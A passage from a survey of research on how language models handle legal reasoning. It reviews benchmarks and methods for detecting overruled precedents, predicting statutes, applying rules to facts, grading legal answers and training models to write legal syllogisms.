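| Qwen3-235B | 2.1% | 1.3% | 97.5% |

The third task is easy because a model only has to compare two dates. A 1987 decision, for example, cannot overrule one from 1991. A program that always answered "false" would score 100% on this task and zero on the second, so Qwen3's 97.5% is no evidence that it understood the opinions.

The second task requires finding the overruling in the text, but results also depend heavily on how readily a model gives a definite answer. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered "unknown" 131 times and "false" 5 times, while GPT-5 answered "unknown" 3 times and "false" 55 times. GPT-5 has the higher score, but its errors are more dangerous because a lawyer who reads "false" may keep relying on an overruled precedent.

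On the first task, models sometimes named only one of several overruled cases, which counted as wrong. They also named cases that the decision mentioned but did not overrule, or did not mention at all. For a 1914 decision, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite named a case from 1925. Older opinions were harder, especially for GPT-5, which got 82.5% right for decisions since 1954 but 35.3% for those before 1882, a rough figure because that group has only 17 pairs.

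Zhang and colleagues gave the models the document that contained the answer. But a lawyer usually has the older case and needs to know whether a later court has overruled it, which the older judgment can't show. *Legal Retrieval for Public Defenders* (2026) describes a search tool whose developers, partly for this reason, chose to search earlier briefs and internal documents instead of all case law. Some of these warn about overturned cases.

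Commercial services called citators track how later courts treat each case, but they make mistakes. Demir and Canbaz (2026), in *Validate Your Authority*, tested whether models could do this work, using 239 later decisions that the services had flagged as treating an earlier case negatively. The models read the relevant passage and chose among five broad labels, such as "criticised or questioned". Gemini 2.5 Flash did best, with 79.1% accuracy, but it missed nine of the 30 treatments that had invalidated the earlier case. Overall accuracy is a poor guide to the most serious errors because the data contained far more treatments that only distinguished the earlier case, which leaves it in force.

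Giving a model an official record of replaced documents helps only if the record is complete. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models checked whether cited documents were still in force, and were nearly perfect when given a correct record. But when the record lacked some replacements, they caught markedly fewer of the missing ones than when they had only the texts. Labelling the record as unverified or incomplete largely fixed the problem for three of the four models, though they also raised more false alarms.

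### Choosing among valid rules

A rule can pass all these checks and still be the wrong one. *SG-LegalCite* gives an example from negligence law. English courts use a test from a case called *Caparo* to decide whether one person owed another a duty of care, while Singapore's courts use a two-stage test from *Spandeck*. A search based on the facts of a Singapore case could easily return *Caparo*, which is real and relevant but not binding there.

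Searches on this benchmark worked much better when they included the legal principle as well as the facts. The best model, SaulLM-7B, ranked 1,000 cases, one of which the court had cited. It put that case first 5.9% of the time using the facts alone and 24.4% of the time with the principle added.

But the principle came from the finished judgment, which a lawyer starting a case doesn't have. In a smaller test of 50 searches, DeepSeek-V3 predicted the principle from the facts. The cited case ranked first in 5 searches using the facts alone, 7 with the predicted principle and 18 with the real one, so much of the difficulty lies in working out which principle matters.

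For statutes, Chi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Legal Article Prediction via Tight Collaboration*, divide this work between two models:

1. A classifier, a small model trained on past cases, reads the facts and proposes the three most likely articles.
2. GPT-4o splits each article into the circumstances in which it applies, what it requires, forbids or permits, and the conduct it describes.
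3. GPT-4o looks for facts that correspond to each element. An article matches only if every element fits.
4. GPT-4o chooses the applicable article or articles from those that match. If none seems relevant, it may look beyond the three candidates.

The last step is necessary because several articles can match the same facts. Someone who breaks into a house and destroys valuable property may meet the conditions for both unlawful entry and property damage, but a court might apply only the second.

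Training penalizes the classifier when its top three articles omit a correct one. The printed formula would lower the missing article's probability instead of raising it, but this is probably a misprint, because the top three improved. For the European cases, the share of correct articles included in the top three rose from 88.8% to 92.8%.

Chi and colleagues tested the system on 986 cases from the European Court of Human Rights and 29,388 Chinese criminal cases. The table shows accuracy:

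| System | European cases | Chinese cases |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 58.0% | 75.0% |
| GPT-4o alone | 21.6% | 58.0% |
| Both | 83.2% | 87.6% |
| Both, without testing the conditions | 82.3% | 86.2% |
| Both, without the final choice | 28.7% | 59.5% |

The combination is much better than either model alone, but testing the conditions adds only about one percentage point. Most of the benefit comes from the final choice of articles. Without it, the system returns too many, because broad articles match easily. The right to a fair trial, for example, is relevant to a large share of the European cases. GPT-4o alone found most of the correct European articles, with an average recall of 85.5%, but it also added too many wrong ones.

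These results cover a fairly narrow set of rules. The Chinese data include only 73 articles, each appearing more than 1,000 times, so they don't show whether the system can find a rare provision. The European data include ten articles, and the answer key lists the articles that applicants said a state had violated, whether or not the court agreed.

The answer key may also be too strict. In one European case, someone seized a driver's car at a checkpoint, and the authorities told the driver they could not help. GPT-4o on its own chose the right to a fair trial, while the combined system chose the expected answer, the protection of property. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that the right to a fair trial may have been a secondary issue, and that some articles missing from the answer key may also apply. Some answers marked wrong may therefore be rules that a lawyer would have argued.

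## Applying the rule to the facts

Subsumption has to cover every condition of the rule, including the conditions of any exception. For Marta Weber's deposit there are five:

| Condition | Facts | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Lindner holds a deposit | 1,200 euros | Yes |
| The lease has ended | 1 March | Yes |
| Exception: Lindner sent Weber a list of damage | Sent 10 April | Yes |
| Exception: the list is itemised | Nothing known about its contents | Unknown |
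| Exception: the list went out within 30 days | Day 40 | No |

Weber has a claim only if the first two conditions hold, and the exception defeats it only if the last three all hold, so the single "no" determines the outcome.

Suppose a model skips the time limit. It finds that Lindner sent a list, perhaps an itemised one, and concludes that Lindner may keep the 1,200 euros. Its statements about the facts are true, but its conclusion is the opposite of the correct one.

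A model that skipped the whole exception would still correctly order repayment here, because it would find a deposit and a finished lease. The error would only show in a case where the landlord had sent the list on time.

### How errors add up

Errors compound across steps, as they do across the five parts of an extracted right. If a model gets each of five independent steps right 95% of the time, it gets all five right in about 77% of cases (0.95⁵). With ten steps, the figure falls to about 60%. To get all five right in 95% of cases, the model would need about 99% accuracy on each.

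The 77% figure is based on the assumption that errors are independent, meaning that an error in one step makes an error in another neither more nor less likely. Real errors probably cluster, because a confusing set of facts makes several steps harder at once. The model would get all five steps right 95% of the time if all the errors fell in the same cases, and 75% of the time if no two errors fell in the same case. The 77% is therefore close to the worst possible figure for steps of this accuracy.

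The calculation also applies to the whole chain of reasoning, not to the final answer. A model can reach the right answer by luck, as it does when it ignores the exception in Weber's case.

### German exam cases

Nagl and colleagues designed *BenGER* to test subsumption in full written answers. It has 596 exam-style cases in civil, criminal and public law. A German journal for law students had already published 581 of them, each with an expert's solution. The team wrote the other 15 for the benchmark, so these cases were new to the models. *BenGER* also has 531 short questions about basic legal principles, which require a yes or no with reasons.

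In May 2026, 12 systems answered them without search or other tools. GPT-5.4-mini then compared each case solution with the expert's and gave it up to 100 points:

- 20 points for the correct result
- 15 points each for knowledge of the law and for subsumption
- 10 points each for spotting the issues, citing the right provisions, treating the difficult points in depth, and following the four-step method
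- 10 points in total for organisation, terminology and formalities

An answer needs 50 points to pass, and the right result alone earns far fewer. The grader's instructions also forbid awarding points for legal buzzwords used without a definition or subsumption.

| | New cases: average score | New cases: passed | Published cases: average score | Published cases: passed | Short questions: correct yes or no |
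|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 | 93% | 58.7 | 76% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 | 93% | 61.8 | 83% | 83% |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 | 100% | 60.4 | 78% | 79% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 | 73% | 51.5 | 50% | 81% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.6 | 73% | 49.7 | 46% | 71% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1 | 67% | 50.1 | 45% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9 | 20% | 35.9 | 6% | 73% |
| Llama 4 | 37.8 | 20% | 36.1 | 4% | 77% |
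| People with AI | 65.7 | 88% | | | |
| People without AI | 50.0 | 52% | | | |

The other four systems scored between 42 and 64 on the new cases. With only 15 cases, the margins of error are about four to eight points either way, so the order of the top three is not reliable.

Llama 4 answered 77% of the short yes-or-no questions correctly, almost as many as GPT-5.4, though always answering "yes" would have been correct for 52% of them. On the published cases, Llama 4 passed only 4%, compared with GPT-5.4's 78%. A yes-or-no test can therefore make two models look similar when only one of them can write a passable legal analysis.

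Nearly all of the 12 systems did worse on the published cases, even though some of those cases may have been in the models' training data. None of the systems is among the strongest models of December 2026.

### Who the humans were

The human scores come from 33 participants: 14 law students, seven law graduates, seven trainees between their two state examinations, and five people with no legal training. The best models therefore did better than a group made up largely of students. The test does not compare the models with experienced judges or lawyers.

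Nagl and colleagues gave participants two hours for each case and randomly decided whether they could use AI. Without AI, participants could still use statutes, legal databases and the internet. They produced 65 solutions without AI and 155 with it, because they could decline a case and the less experienced ones more often declined to work without AI.

That should have left a relatively strong group working without AI, so Nagl and colleagues regard the 15.7-point gap as a lower bound on the benefit. But the 23 people who submitted solutions under both conditions gained slightly less, 13.1 points on average. The benefit seems real, but its exact size is uncertain.

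People using AI scored almost the same as the four leading closed models did alone (65.7 against 65.8). On average, there is no sign that they improved on what a good model would have written by itself. But nobody recorded which tools they used, so they may still have contributed a lot in individual cases, for example by correcting a weaker model's draft.

### Shallow answers, wrong provisions and detached conclusions

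One of the two common failures was an answer of more than 2,000 words that earned no more than half marks for subsumption and for depth. In Weber's case, such an answer might discuss the purpose of deposits for several pages and compare the two dates in half a sentence. Among the published cases, 992 of 6,959 answers (14%) had this problem.

This category was most frequent in the leading closed models, at 20%, but that doesn't mean they are worse at subsumption. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 wrote well over 2,600 words on average, while Llama 4 wrote about 700, so Llama 4's answers could hardly ever fall into this category, however shallow they were.

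In the second kind of failure, the model follows the method but applies the wrong provisions. This happened in 541 answers (8%), and more often in open-weight models (11%) than in the leading closed ones (3%). If a model applies the rule for commercial leases to Weber's flat, checking each condition carefully doesn't correct the mistake and makes it more convincing.

A model's answer could also fail to follow from its reasoning. For example, a model might calculate that Lindner posted the list on day 40, state that this was too late, and then conclude that Lindner may keep the deposit. On the published cases, the grader found only 16 wrong results after sound subsumption and 18 correct results after weak subsumption. On the short questions, it found 222 of the first kind and 175 of the second among 6,365 answers, or about 3% each.

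The true numbers may be higher. The same grader scored both the reasoning and the result with access to the expert's solution, and it may have marked the reasoning down whenever the result was wrong.

### Checking the model grader

To check GPT-5.4-mini's grading, five reviewers marked 45 answers to the new cases without knowing who or what had written them. People wrote 15 of the answers without AI and 15 with it, and models wrote the other 15. Each answer received three reviews.

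| GPT-5.4-mini compared with the reviewers' average | Human-written answers | Model-written answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation of scores | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Agreement on pass or fail (kappa) | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Average difference per answer | 10.8 points | 13.1 points |
| Reviewers it could replace | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The kappa of 0.60 mentioned earlier applies only to answers written by people. Agreement was lower on model-written answers, which determine the models' scores.

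The last row comes from a statistical test of whether a model could replace a human reviewer. For each reviewer, the test compares how closely the model's scores and that reviewer's scores match those of the other reviewers. The model passes if it can replace at least half of the reviewers. Nagl and colleagues tested six model graders, and none passed on the model-written answers. Both the passes and the failures are uncertain because there were so few answers and reviewers.

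The reviewers' highest and lowest scores for the same answer differed by 24 points on average, so a typical difference of 11 or 13 points is not extreme. GPT-5.4-mini also showed almost no overall tendency to be too strict or too lenient.

The ranking of the systems is more reliable than their scores. All six graders ranked the 12 systems in nearly the same order, but the share of answers they passed ranged from 58% to 88%. With Gemini 3.1 Pro as the grader, the three best systems would have scored in the low 80s instead of the upper 60s. The human reviewers' marks suggest that Gemini's scores for model-written answers were about 18 points too high.

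### Right decisions on incomplete grounds

A model can reach the correct decision for the wrong reason. *RGDT-Bench* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two answers that both correctly reject a claim. One rejects it because the claimant missed a deadline, but overlooks a valid waiver of that deadline. The other recognises the waiver and rejects the claim because there was no coverage. A test that scores only the decision would rate both answers equally, but the first answer's reasoning would lead a model to wrongly reject a late claim that had both a waiver and coverage.

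Zhao and colleagues collected 452 cases in which a written rule determines the answer. The cases come from government policies, contracts, administrative regulations and the rules for basketball transactions, not from court judgments. The models receive the relevant rules and facts, so they don't have to find the law. Some versions of the cases add similar-looking but irrelevant passages, or place the rules and facts in a longer document.

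Six open-weight models produced 86,784 answers. GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the claims that each model had made in its reasoning, without access to the answer key. A program then checked five things:

1. Did the model use the right rule for each condition?
2. Did it judge every required condition correctly?
3. Did the evidence support each judgement?
4. Did it combine the judgements as the rule requires?
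5. Was the final decision correct?

An answer had complete grounds only if it passed all five checks.

| Model | Correct decisions | Correct decisions with complete grounds | Correct decisions whose grounds were incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 43.9% | 10.7% | 76.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 49.1% | 26.1% | 48.8% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 74.4% | 47.9% | 36.7% |
| gpt-oss-120B | 77.7% | 56.3% | 28.9% |
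| Qwen3.5-9B | 83.8% | 63.5% | 25.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 87.7% | 66.6% | 24.8% |

The first two columns are shares of all answers. The last is a share of the correct answers only, and it averages 40.2%. Models that decided more cases correctly also gave complete grounds more often, but even the best model gave grounds with an omission or error in a quarter of its correct answers.

An answer marked "incomplete" can still be correct. One that rejects Lindner's defence only because the list was ten days late gives a sufficient reason, but it could fail this test if the answer key also required a finding on whether the list was itemised. When Zhao and colleagues dropped the fourth check, which covers how the judgements lead to the decision, the average fell only to 35.7%.

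About 32% of the correct answers with incomplete grounds had a more serious failure, a missing or mistaken judgement about a condition. Multiplying this average by the average share of correct answers with incomplete grounds suggests that it happened in roughly one correct answer in eight. Mistaken judgements outnumbered missing ones by about three to one. The most frequent problem overall was failing to connect a judgement to the rule that governs it.

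The failures tended to occur together. Of the 1,237 answers that misjudged a condition, 1,088 also failed another check. Part of this overlap comes from the test's design, since a wrong judgement can easily cause an error in the step that combines the judgements.

The original instructions didn't explicitly ask for every ground. But when Zhao and colleagues added that request, the average share of correct answers with incomplete grounds fell by only two percentage points, and by just over one when the models had to fill in structured fields.

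Nagl and colleagues found very few correct results with weak reasoning, so the two benchmarks' results seem to conflict. This is partly because *BenGER* counts reasoning as weak only if the answer gets a low overall mark for subsumption, while a single missing ground fails an answer in the other benchmark. Model graders may also overlook these gaps. Zhao and colleagues tested 18 of them on random pairs of correct answers, one with complete grounds and one with incomplete grounds, and measured how often each grader scored the complete answer higher. Guessing would give 50%, the best grader reached 57%, and GPT-6.1 Sol reached 56%.

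GPT-6.1 Sol's figure rose to 71% when the test included wrong decisions, so the model seems to rely heavily on whether the decision is right. But these graders had no answer key, whereas the *BenGER* grader had an expert's solution. The labels seem fairly sound, since three legal professionals reviewed 720 answers and their majority verdict matched the automatic label in 87% of cases.

### Exceptions to exceptions

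Subsumption becomes harder when an exception has its own exceptions. Simpson, Kozak and Doake (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, tested this partly with an invented law about spacecraft crews:

- **A:** An applicant needs 500 flight hours and a pilot's licence.
- **B:** Applicants aged 60 or over are exempt from this requirement.
- **C:** The age exemption does not apply to orbital missions.
- **D:** Applicants with at least 1,000 flight hours are always exempt.

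With ∨ for "or", an applicant gets past this requirement if:

A ∨ (B ∧ ¬C) ∨ D

A 59-year-old applicant has 1,000 flight hours but no licence. The applicant fails A for lack of a licence and B for being too young, but meets D, which is enough on its own. In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 rejected this applicant in all three attempts, while GPT-5.4 was right every time. The two Claude models apparently treated the exemption for experienced pilots as if it also depended on age.

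*Confidently Wrong* promotes software made by Aethis, where all three authors work. The software uses a language model to turn legal texts into code, and a conventional program then applies the code to each case. The software got all 225 test cases right, but this was guaranteed because the answer key consists of the same coded rules that the program runs. The results for the language models are more informative.

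Of the 225 cases, 99 concern two requirements for British citizenship, 68 the spacecraft law, and 58 a construction insurance policy with five levels of exceptions. The leading models made no mistakes on the citizenship cases, which offer several alternative routes but no long chains of exceptions. On the other two sets, the results changed between March and April 2026:

| Model | Spacecraft, March | Spacecraft, April | Insurance, March | Insurance, April |
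|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 68 of 68 | | 56 of 58 | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | | 68 of 68 | | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61 of 68 | 67 of 68 | | 74 of 74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 62 of 68 | 60 of 68 | | 72 of 74 |
| GPT-5-mini | 51 of 68 | | | |

The April insurance test includes 16 additional cases. GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 improved even though the prompts and model names stayed the same. Simpson and colleagues conclude that a test result may not describe the model a user gets a month later. The warning is fair, although their company sells an alternative. But most of the failures the paper's title refers to had disappeared by April, before this version came out in July.

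The March errors were systematic. All of them were wrongful rejections, and Opus 4.6 repeated its seven mistakes in all ten further attempts at each case, so a majority vote would not have helped. When the team told it to consider each exemption separately, the wrongful rejections fell from seven to four, but the instruction also made the model too generous with exemptions, and it wrongly accepted 20 applicants, including one with 499 flight hours.

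Simpson and colleagues also corrected two earlier results that had made language models look worse. They had reported that GPT-5.4 solved only 7 of 11 insurance cases when set to do little reasoning before answering, but withdrew that result after the model solved all 11 in a new test. They had also reported a score of 3 of 11 for GPT-5.3, but their test program had cut off some of its answers, and the correct score was 7.

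The April test used 20 harder insurance cases written for it. GPT-5.4 solved all 20 at its low reasoning setting and 19 at its default setting, where it did no extended reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 solved 19 and Opus 4.7 solved 18.

Sonnet, Opus and the default GPT-5.4 all failed the same case, about damage that builders cause to sound property to reach a defective part. The policy normally excludes such damage but covers it on projects worth at least £100 million. This project was worth £200 million, and the three models concluded that the policy covered the damage. According to the answer key, the policy does not cover it because the damage did not result from the failure of the defective part. That is an earlier condition for cover, and the exception for larger projects does not remove it.

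The models may not have been wrong. A non-lawyer wrote the insurance cases and their answers, and no construction insurance professional has checked them. A lawyer might argue that cover for damage done to reach a defect should not depend on whether the defect caused that damage.

### LegalBench's rule tasks

LegalBench, a widely used collection of 162 mostly short tasks in US law, provides a test whose questions and answers Aethis did not write. Simpson and colleagues used nine of the tasks. They chose three because each requires checking several conditions:

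- **Hearsay:** does a piece of evidence count as an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it says is true?
- **Personal jurisdiction:** does a court have power over a particular defendant?
- **J.Crew blocker:** does a loan contract stop the borrower from moving valuable intellectual property out of the lenders' reach?

| Task | Cases | Sonnet 4.6 | Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.4 | Aethis software |
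|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay | 47 | 74.5% | 83.0% | 85.1% | 95.7% |
| Personal jurisdiction | 25 | 96.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% | 96.0% |
| J.Crew blocker | 27 | 59.3% | 96.3% | 92.6% | 100% |

The software's score was not guaranteed here, because Sonnet 4.6 first had to extract the facts from each text. On hearsay, the same model scored 21 points lower when it both extracted the facts and applied the rule, which is some evidence that separating the two steps can help.

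The paper's headline advantage of 41 percentage points is much weaker evidence. It comes from a comparison with Sonnet 4.6 on 27 cases about J.Crew blockers, and Opus 4.7 missed only one of those cases. For these three tasks, the team also separated development cases from test cases only afterwards, so some of its guidance for the software may reflect the test cases.

The other six tasks mostly involve classifying texts. GPT-5.4 did badly on several of them, apparently because it handled the standard LegalBench prompt poorly. Simpson and colleagues warn against treating those scores as a measure of the model's ability.

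### Valid arguments and correct law

An argument is formally valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. A valid argument can still be legally wrong. Suppose Lindner had sent the list on day 20, and a model used an outdated version of the rule that allowed only ten days. Its conclusion that Lindner must return the deposit would follow from the premises, but it would be wrong because the current rule allows 30 days.

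The reverse can also happen. Under the deposit rule, a landlord who sends no itemised list in time must return the money. If Lindner did send one in time, most lawyers would conclude that it may keep the deposit for now. This does not formally follow, because the rule covers only cases without a timely list, and some other rule might still require repayment. The inference is valid only with the added premise that the landlord must pay *only* if there is no timely list. Whether the rule means this is a question of legal interpretation and can't be settled by logic.

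*The ability of large language models to reason logically* (2025), an article in a Slovak law journal, tested whether ChatGPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Copilot, Grok 4 and Perplexity fall for five typical logical errors in legal reasoning. Each system received one version of the task worded as a layperson might put it and another worded by an expert. All five repeatedly made logical mistakes, and they gave more convincing answers only when the expert version spelled out the task.

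This difference suggests that some failures came from not recognising what the question required rather than from an inability to draw the inference. For someone like Weber, who would ask in everyday language, the effect is the same either way. The article attributes the results to a fundamental difference between generating text statistically and reasoning legally. Tests of five products from 2025 can't establish that, especially when a clearer question improved the answers.

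Another way to test logic separately from knowledge is to use valid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. For example, the argument "all mammals can fly, whales are mammals, so whales can fly" is valid, although its first premise is false. Someone who rejects it because whales can't fly is judging the conclusion instead of the reasoning, a tendency psychologists call belief bias.

Belief bias would be a serious fault in a legal tool, because correct results can seem unreasonable. Under the deposit rule, a landlord who sends the list one day late has to return all 1,200 euros, even if the tenant has wrecked the kitchen. A model with this bias might wrongly treat the list as on time because the correct result seems too harsh.

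One of the spacecraft cases comes close to such a test. The applicant is a dolphin with 1,200 flight hours. It qualifies under the invented law's exemption for experienced pilots, since the only species the law excludes is a different one. GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 accepted the dolphin in all three attempts, and Opus 4.6 rejected it in all three. But Opus 4.6 also rejected human applicants who relied on the same exemption, so its mistake probably had nothing to do with the applicant being a dolphin.

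## Prompting, training and retrieval that impose legal structure

Because models often skip or misjudge a condition, researchers have tried to make them write out the whole legal syllogism by instructing them to, training them further, and supplying legal texts in an ordered form. They hope that making a model state the rule and the facts separately will also improve its reasoning.

That doesn't follow automatically. Asked for a syllogism about Marta Weber's deposit, a model could write:

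- Major premise: a landlord must return the deposit within 30 days unless it sends an itemised list in that time.
- Minor premise: Lindner sent Weber a list on 10 April.
- Conclusion: Lindner may keep the deposit.

A model can set out a legal syllogism correctly, with two true premises, and still fail to apply the rule, for example by not comparing the relevant dates. Prompting, training or retrieval can improve the premises, the application of the rule, or only the layout. Most studies measure none of these directly, because they score the final answer or its wording.

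### Asking for a syllogism

Jiang and Yang (2023), in *Legal Syllogism Prompting*, tried the simplest approach, a prompt that defined the major premise as the law article, the minor premise as the facts and the conclusion as the judgment. The prompt then gave the case and ended with "Let us use legal syllogism to think and output the judgment". They compared this with asking for the judgment directly and with the usual instruction to think step by step.

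Jiang and Yang asked the GPT-3 model text-davinci-003 to name the charge in Chinese criminal cases from CAIL2018, a public dataset. When asked directly, the model got only about 30% of the full test set right, often because it used the wrong name for an offence. For example, it answered "drunk driving" where Chinese law has a broader crime of "dangerous driving". They therefore picked eight common charges, mostly ones the model handled better, and drew 100 cases for each.

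| Prompt | text-davinci-003 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 64.5% | 13.1% |
| Step by step | 58.8% | 49.3% |
| Legal syllogism | 68.5% | 40.4% |

On the newer model, the syllogism prompt scored four points higher than a direct question, a gain of 32 cases out of 800. It scored almost ten points higher than step-by-step prompting, which did worse than the direct question. On text-davinci-002, step-by-step prompting did best, but that model's output was so erratic that Jiang and Yang don't regard its scores as real accuracies.

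Two examples suggest how the syllogism prompt helped. In one case, a man kicked another to the ground and forced him to give up a phone worth 840 yuan. With a step-by-step prompt, the model treated these as two separate acts and answered "theft and assault". With the syllogism prompt, it first stated the law on robbery and then gave the right charge. In another case, a thief had surrendered to the police, and the step-by-step prompt led the model to answer "theft and surrender". Stating the rule first probably helps the model identify which facts matter and which belong together, which would improve how it applies the rule.

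The rule still came from the model's memory. In one case, the model's major premise was that negligently causing serious injury counts as intentional injury, which led to the wrong charge. In a robbery case, the model cited Article 266 instead of Article 263 but named the right charge. Jiang and Yang scored only the charge, so their figures don't show how many correct answers had correct premises.

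Deng, Pei and colleagues, in *Syllogistic Reasoning for Legal Judgment Analysis* (2023), let the model look up the rule. They built the first Chinese dataset for this kind of analysis and split the syllogism into four tasks:

1. Find the relevant articles in a library of statutes. These are the major premise.
2. Describe the four elements of a crime in Chinese legal theory: the offender, the offender's state of mind, the interest that the law protects, and what happened. These are the minor premise.
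3. Decide which articles apply, and explain why.
4. Predict the charge and the penalty.

ChatGPT drafted the answers, and 22 people with a legal background corrected them for 11,239 criminal cases. Deng and colleagues also tested models on a larger set of 23,913 cases, using the courts' actual charges and penalties as the answer key. By removing parts of the method, they showed where ChatGPT's improvement came from:

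| What ChatGPT worked from | Charges found with its first answer |
|---|---|
| The facts alone | 44.3% |
| The elements of the crime, without statutes | 39.9% |
| Statutes and the facts | 52.3% |
| Statutes and the elements of the crime | 55.0% |

Most of the gain came from the statutes. Rewriting the facts as elements of a crime added less than three points, and without statutes it did worse than the facts alone. That comparison is slightly unfair because the model had only its own summary of the facts, which may have omitted something. Still, the method seems to have worked mainly by improving the major premise.

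The gains on penalties were larger but harder to interpret. The score of ChatGLM, a small Chinese model, rose from 9.3% to 49.0%, largely because without the syllogism it often answered that there wasn't enough information to determine a sentence.

### Fluent answers with weak premises

Dai and colleagues grouped the Chinese legal tasks in *LAiW* into three levels. The first covers basic information, including the articles and facts that make up the premises. The second covers short conclusions, such as the charge. The third requires complete texts, such as a court's reasoning or legal advice. These are the scores of five of the 18 models, out of 100:

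| Model | Basic information | Short conclusions | Complete texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 80.9 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| ChatGLM-6B | 51.5 | 37.1 | 52.4 |
| Fuzi-Mingcha | 39.7 | 27.5 | 54.7 |
| HanFei | 37.4 | 16.3 | 53.3 |
| Lawyer-LLaMA | 30.9 | 6.4 | 50.5 |

The last three are small models that their developers trained on Chinese legal texts. Dai and colleagues conclude that such models learned to produce legal prose without the logic of the syllogism.

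The conclusion doesn't fit GPT-4, which did best on the basic tasks. It also relies partly on comparing scores from different scales. The first two levels mostly use F1, while the third measures how many words an answer shares with a reference text, so 54.7 in the last column isn't necessarily better than 39.7 in the first. Scores within a column are comparable, and they support the main point, since Fuzi-Mingcha scored less than half as much as GPT-4 on basic information but almost the same on complete texts.

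Fuzi-Mingcha's developers started from ChatGLM-6B and gave it legal training that included the syllogisms of Deng and colleagues. Its complete texts then scored slightly higher than ChatGLM-6B's, but its scores on the other two levels were about ten points lower. The training also included much other material, so the syllogisms may not have caused the decline, but they didn't prevent it.

Three legal experts also compared the models' texts with the reference texts. When the task was to write a court's reasoning, they preferred Fuzi-Mingcha's version to the reference in 65% of comparisons and GPT-4's in 38%. A model with weak premises can therefore get good ratings both from lawyers and from automatic scoring based on word counts.

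Dai and colleagues recommend more pretraining (the broad initial training in which a model learns to predict words) on legal text, rather than fine-tuning alone. They cite Fuzi-Mingcha and HanFei as evidence. However, LaWGPT and wisdomInterrogatory, which were also pretrained on legal text, had the lowest overall scores of the seven legal models.

### Training models to write syllogisms

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *An Explicit Syllogistic Legal Reasoning Framework for Large Language Models*, trained a small model, Qwen2-7B, to answer every legal question with a syllogism. Their system, SyLeR, has four stages:

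1. **Linking cases to statutes.** A program turns 54,114 Chinese statutes and 435,579 cases into lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and attaches each case to the statute it most resembles.
2. **Retrieval.** For each question, the program finds the most similar statute and then the three most similar cases attached to it. Searching for statutes and cases separately could return cases about a different rule.
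3. **Supervised training.** GPT-4o receives the question, the retrieved texts and the correct answer, and writes ten syllogisms that lead to that answer. Qwen2 learns to imitate them. Each of the two Chinese datasets had only 100 training questions.
4. **Reinforcement learning.** Qwen2 writes its own syllogisms, a formula scores them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

An answer that doesn't have the form of a syllogism gets a reward of zero. For all others, the formula is:

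reward = ½ × similarity of the major premise to the statute + ½ × its average similarity to the three cases + similarity of the minor premise to the question + word overlap between the conclusion and the correct answer

A further term discourages the model from moving too far from what it learned in the supervised stage.

This formula does not check whether the conclusion follows from the premises. The faulty syllogism about Weber's deposit would score well because its major premise closely matches the rule, its minor premise repeats facts from the question, and "Lindner may keep the deposit" shares most of its words with "Lindner must return the deposit". Changing "30 days" to "60 days" in the major premise would hardly affect its similarity to the statute.

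*PoliLegalLM* (2026) makes the same criticism, that SyLeR's reward doesn't sufficiently penalise answers that sound plausible but are legally invalid. Although the paper presents a competing model, SyLeR's reward formula supports the objection.

The main results also measure wording. They use several scores, including ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that an answer shares with the reference, allowing for gaps. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that such measures can't assess logical consistency. These are the ROUGE-L scores on 500 questions from China's legal qualification exam and 500 from members of the public:

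| System | Exam questions | Questions from the public |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing system | 27.1 | 18.5 |
| SyLeR | 29.6 | 21.1 |
| SyLeR without rewards for the premises | 27.5 | 19.8 |
| SyLeR with separate searches for statutes and cases | 29.0 | 20.3 |
| SyLeR without reinforcement learning | 27.2 | 19.0 |

Reinforcement learning helped more than linking the cases to the statutes. But part of the reward was overlap with reference answers, so the increase in overlap isn't surprising. In French, SyLeR scored 27.5 on 195 questions, compared with 26.3 for ordinary fine-tuning. The French collection contains no cases, so SyLeR used a keyword search for a single statute, and the result doesn't test retrieving statutes and cases together.

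Better evidence comes from three law graduates, who rated answers to 50 questions from the public on a scale of 1 to 5. SyLeR averaged 4.65 for correctness and 4.59 for logic, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for a model trained on ordinary step-by-step reasoning. SyLeR's lead was larger for how well the answers were explained (4.66 against 4.12) and how trustworthy they seemed (4.72 against 4.23).

The answers therefore seem to have improved somewhat in substance and more in presentation. The raters didn't see the systems' names, but labelled premises are easy to recognise and may have made the answers look more professional. If the layout increases trust more than correctness, it could make the remaining errors harder to catch.

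Later projects changed the reward. *Unilaw-R1* (2025) has another small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, grade the reasoning for logical consistency and legal validity. These are the right qualities to grade, but *PoliLegalLM* warns that a trained model can inherit its grader's blind spots. The risk is serious, since even GPT-6.1 Sol was barely better than chance at telling complete from incomplete grounds in tests by Zhao and colleagues. *LegalOne* (2026) trains on five tasks of increasing difficulty, from knowledge of statutes to longer legal arguments, and its rewards favour concise reasoning.

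### Checking and correcting each step

Shi, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LegalReasoner*, try to catch errors while the model is still reasoning. They trained two versions of Llama 3.1 70B on Hong Kong judgments, one to reason and one to check. The first lists the points in dispute and then works towards a judgment one step at a time. The second, the verifier, scores each step on three questions:

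- Does it agree with the facts and follow legal logic?
- Does it bring the case closer to a judgment?
- Can the reasoning still reach the right decision from here?

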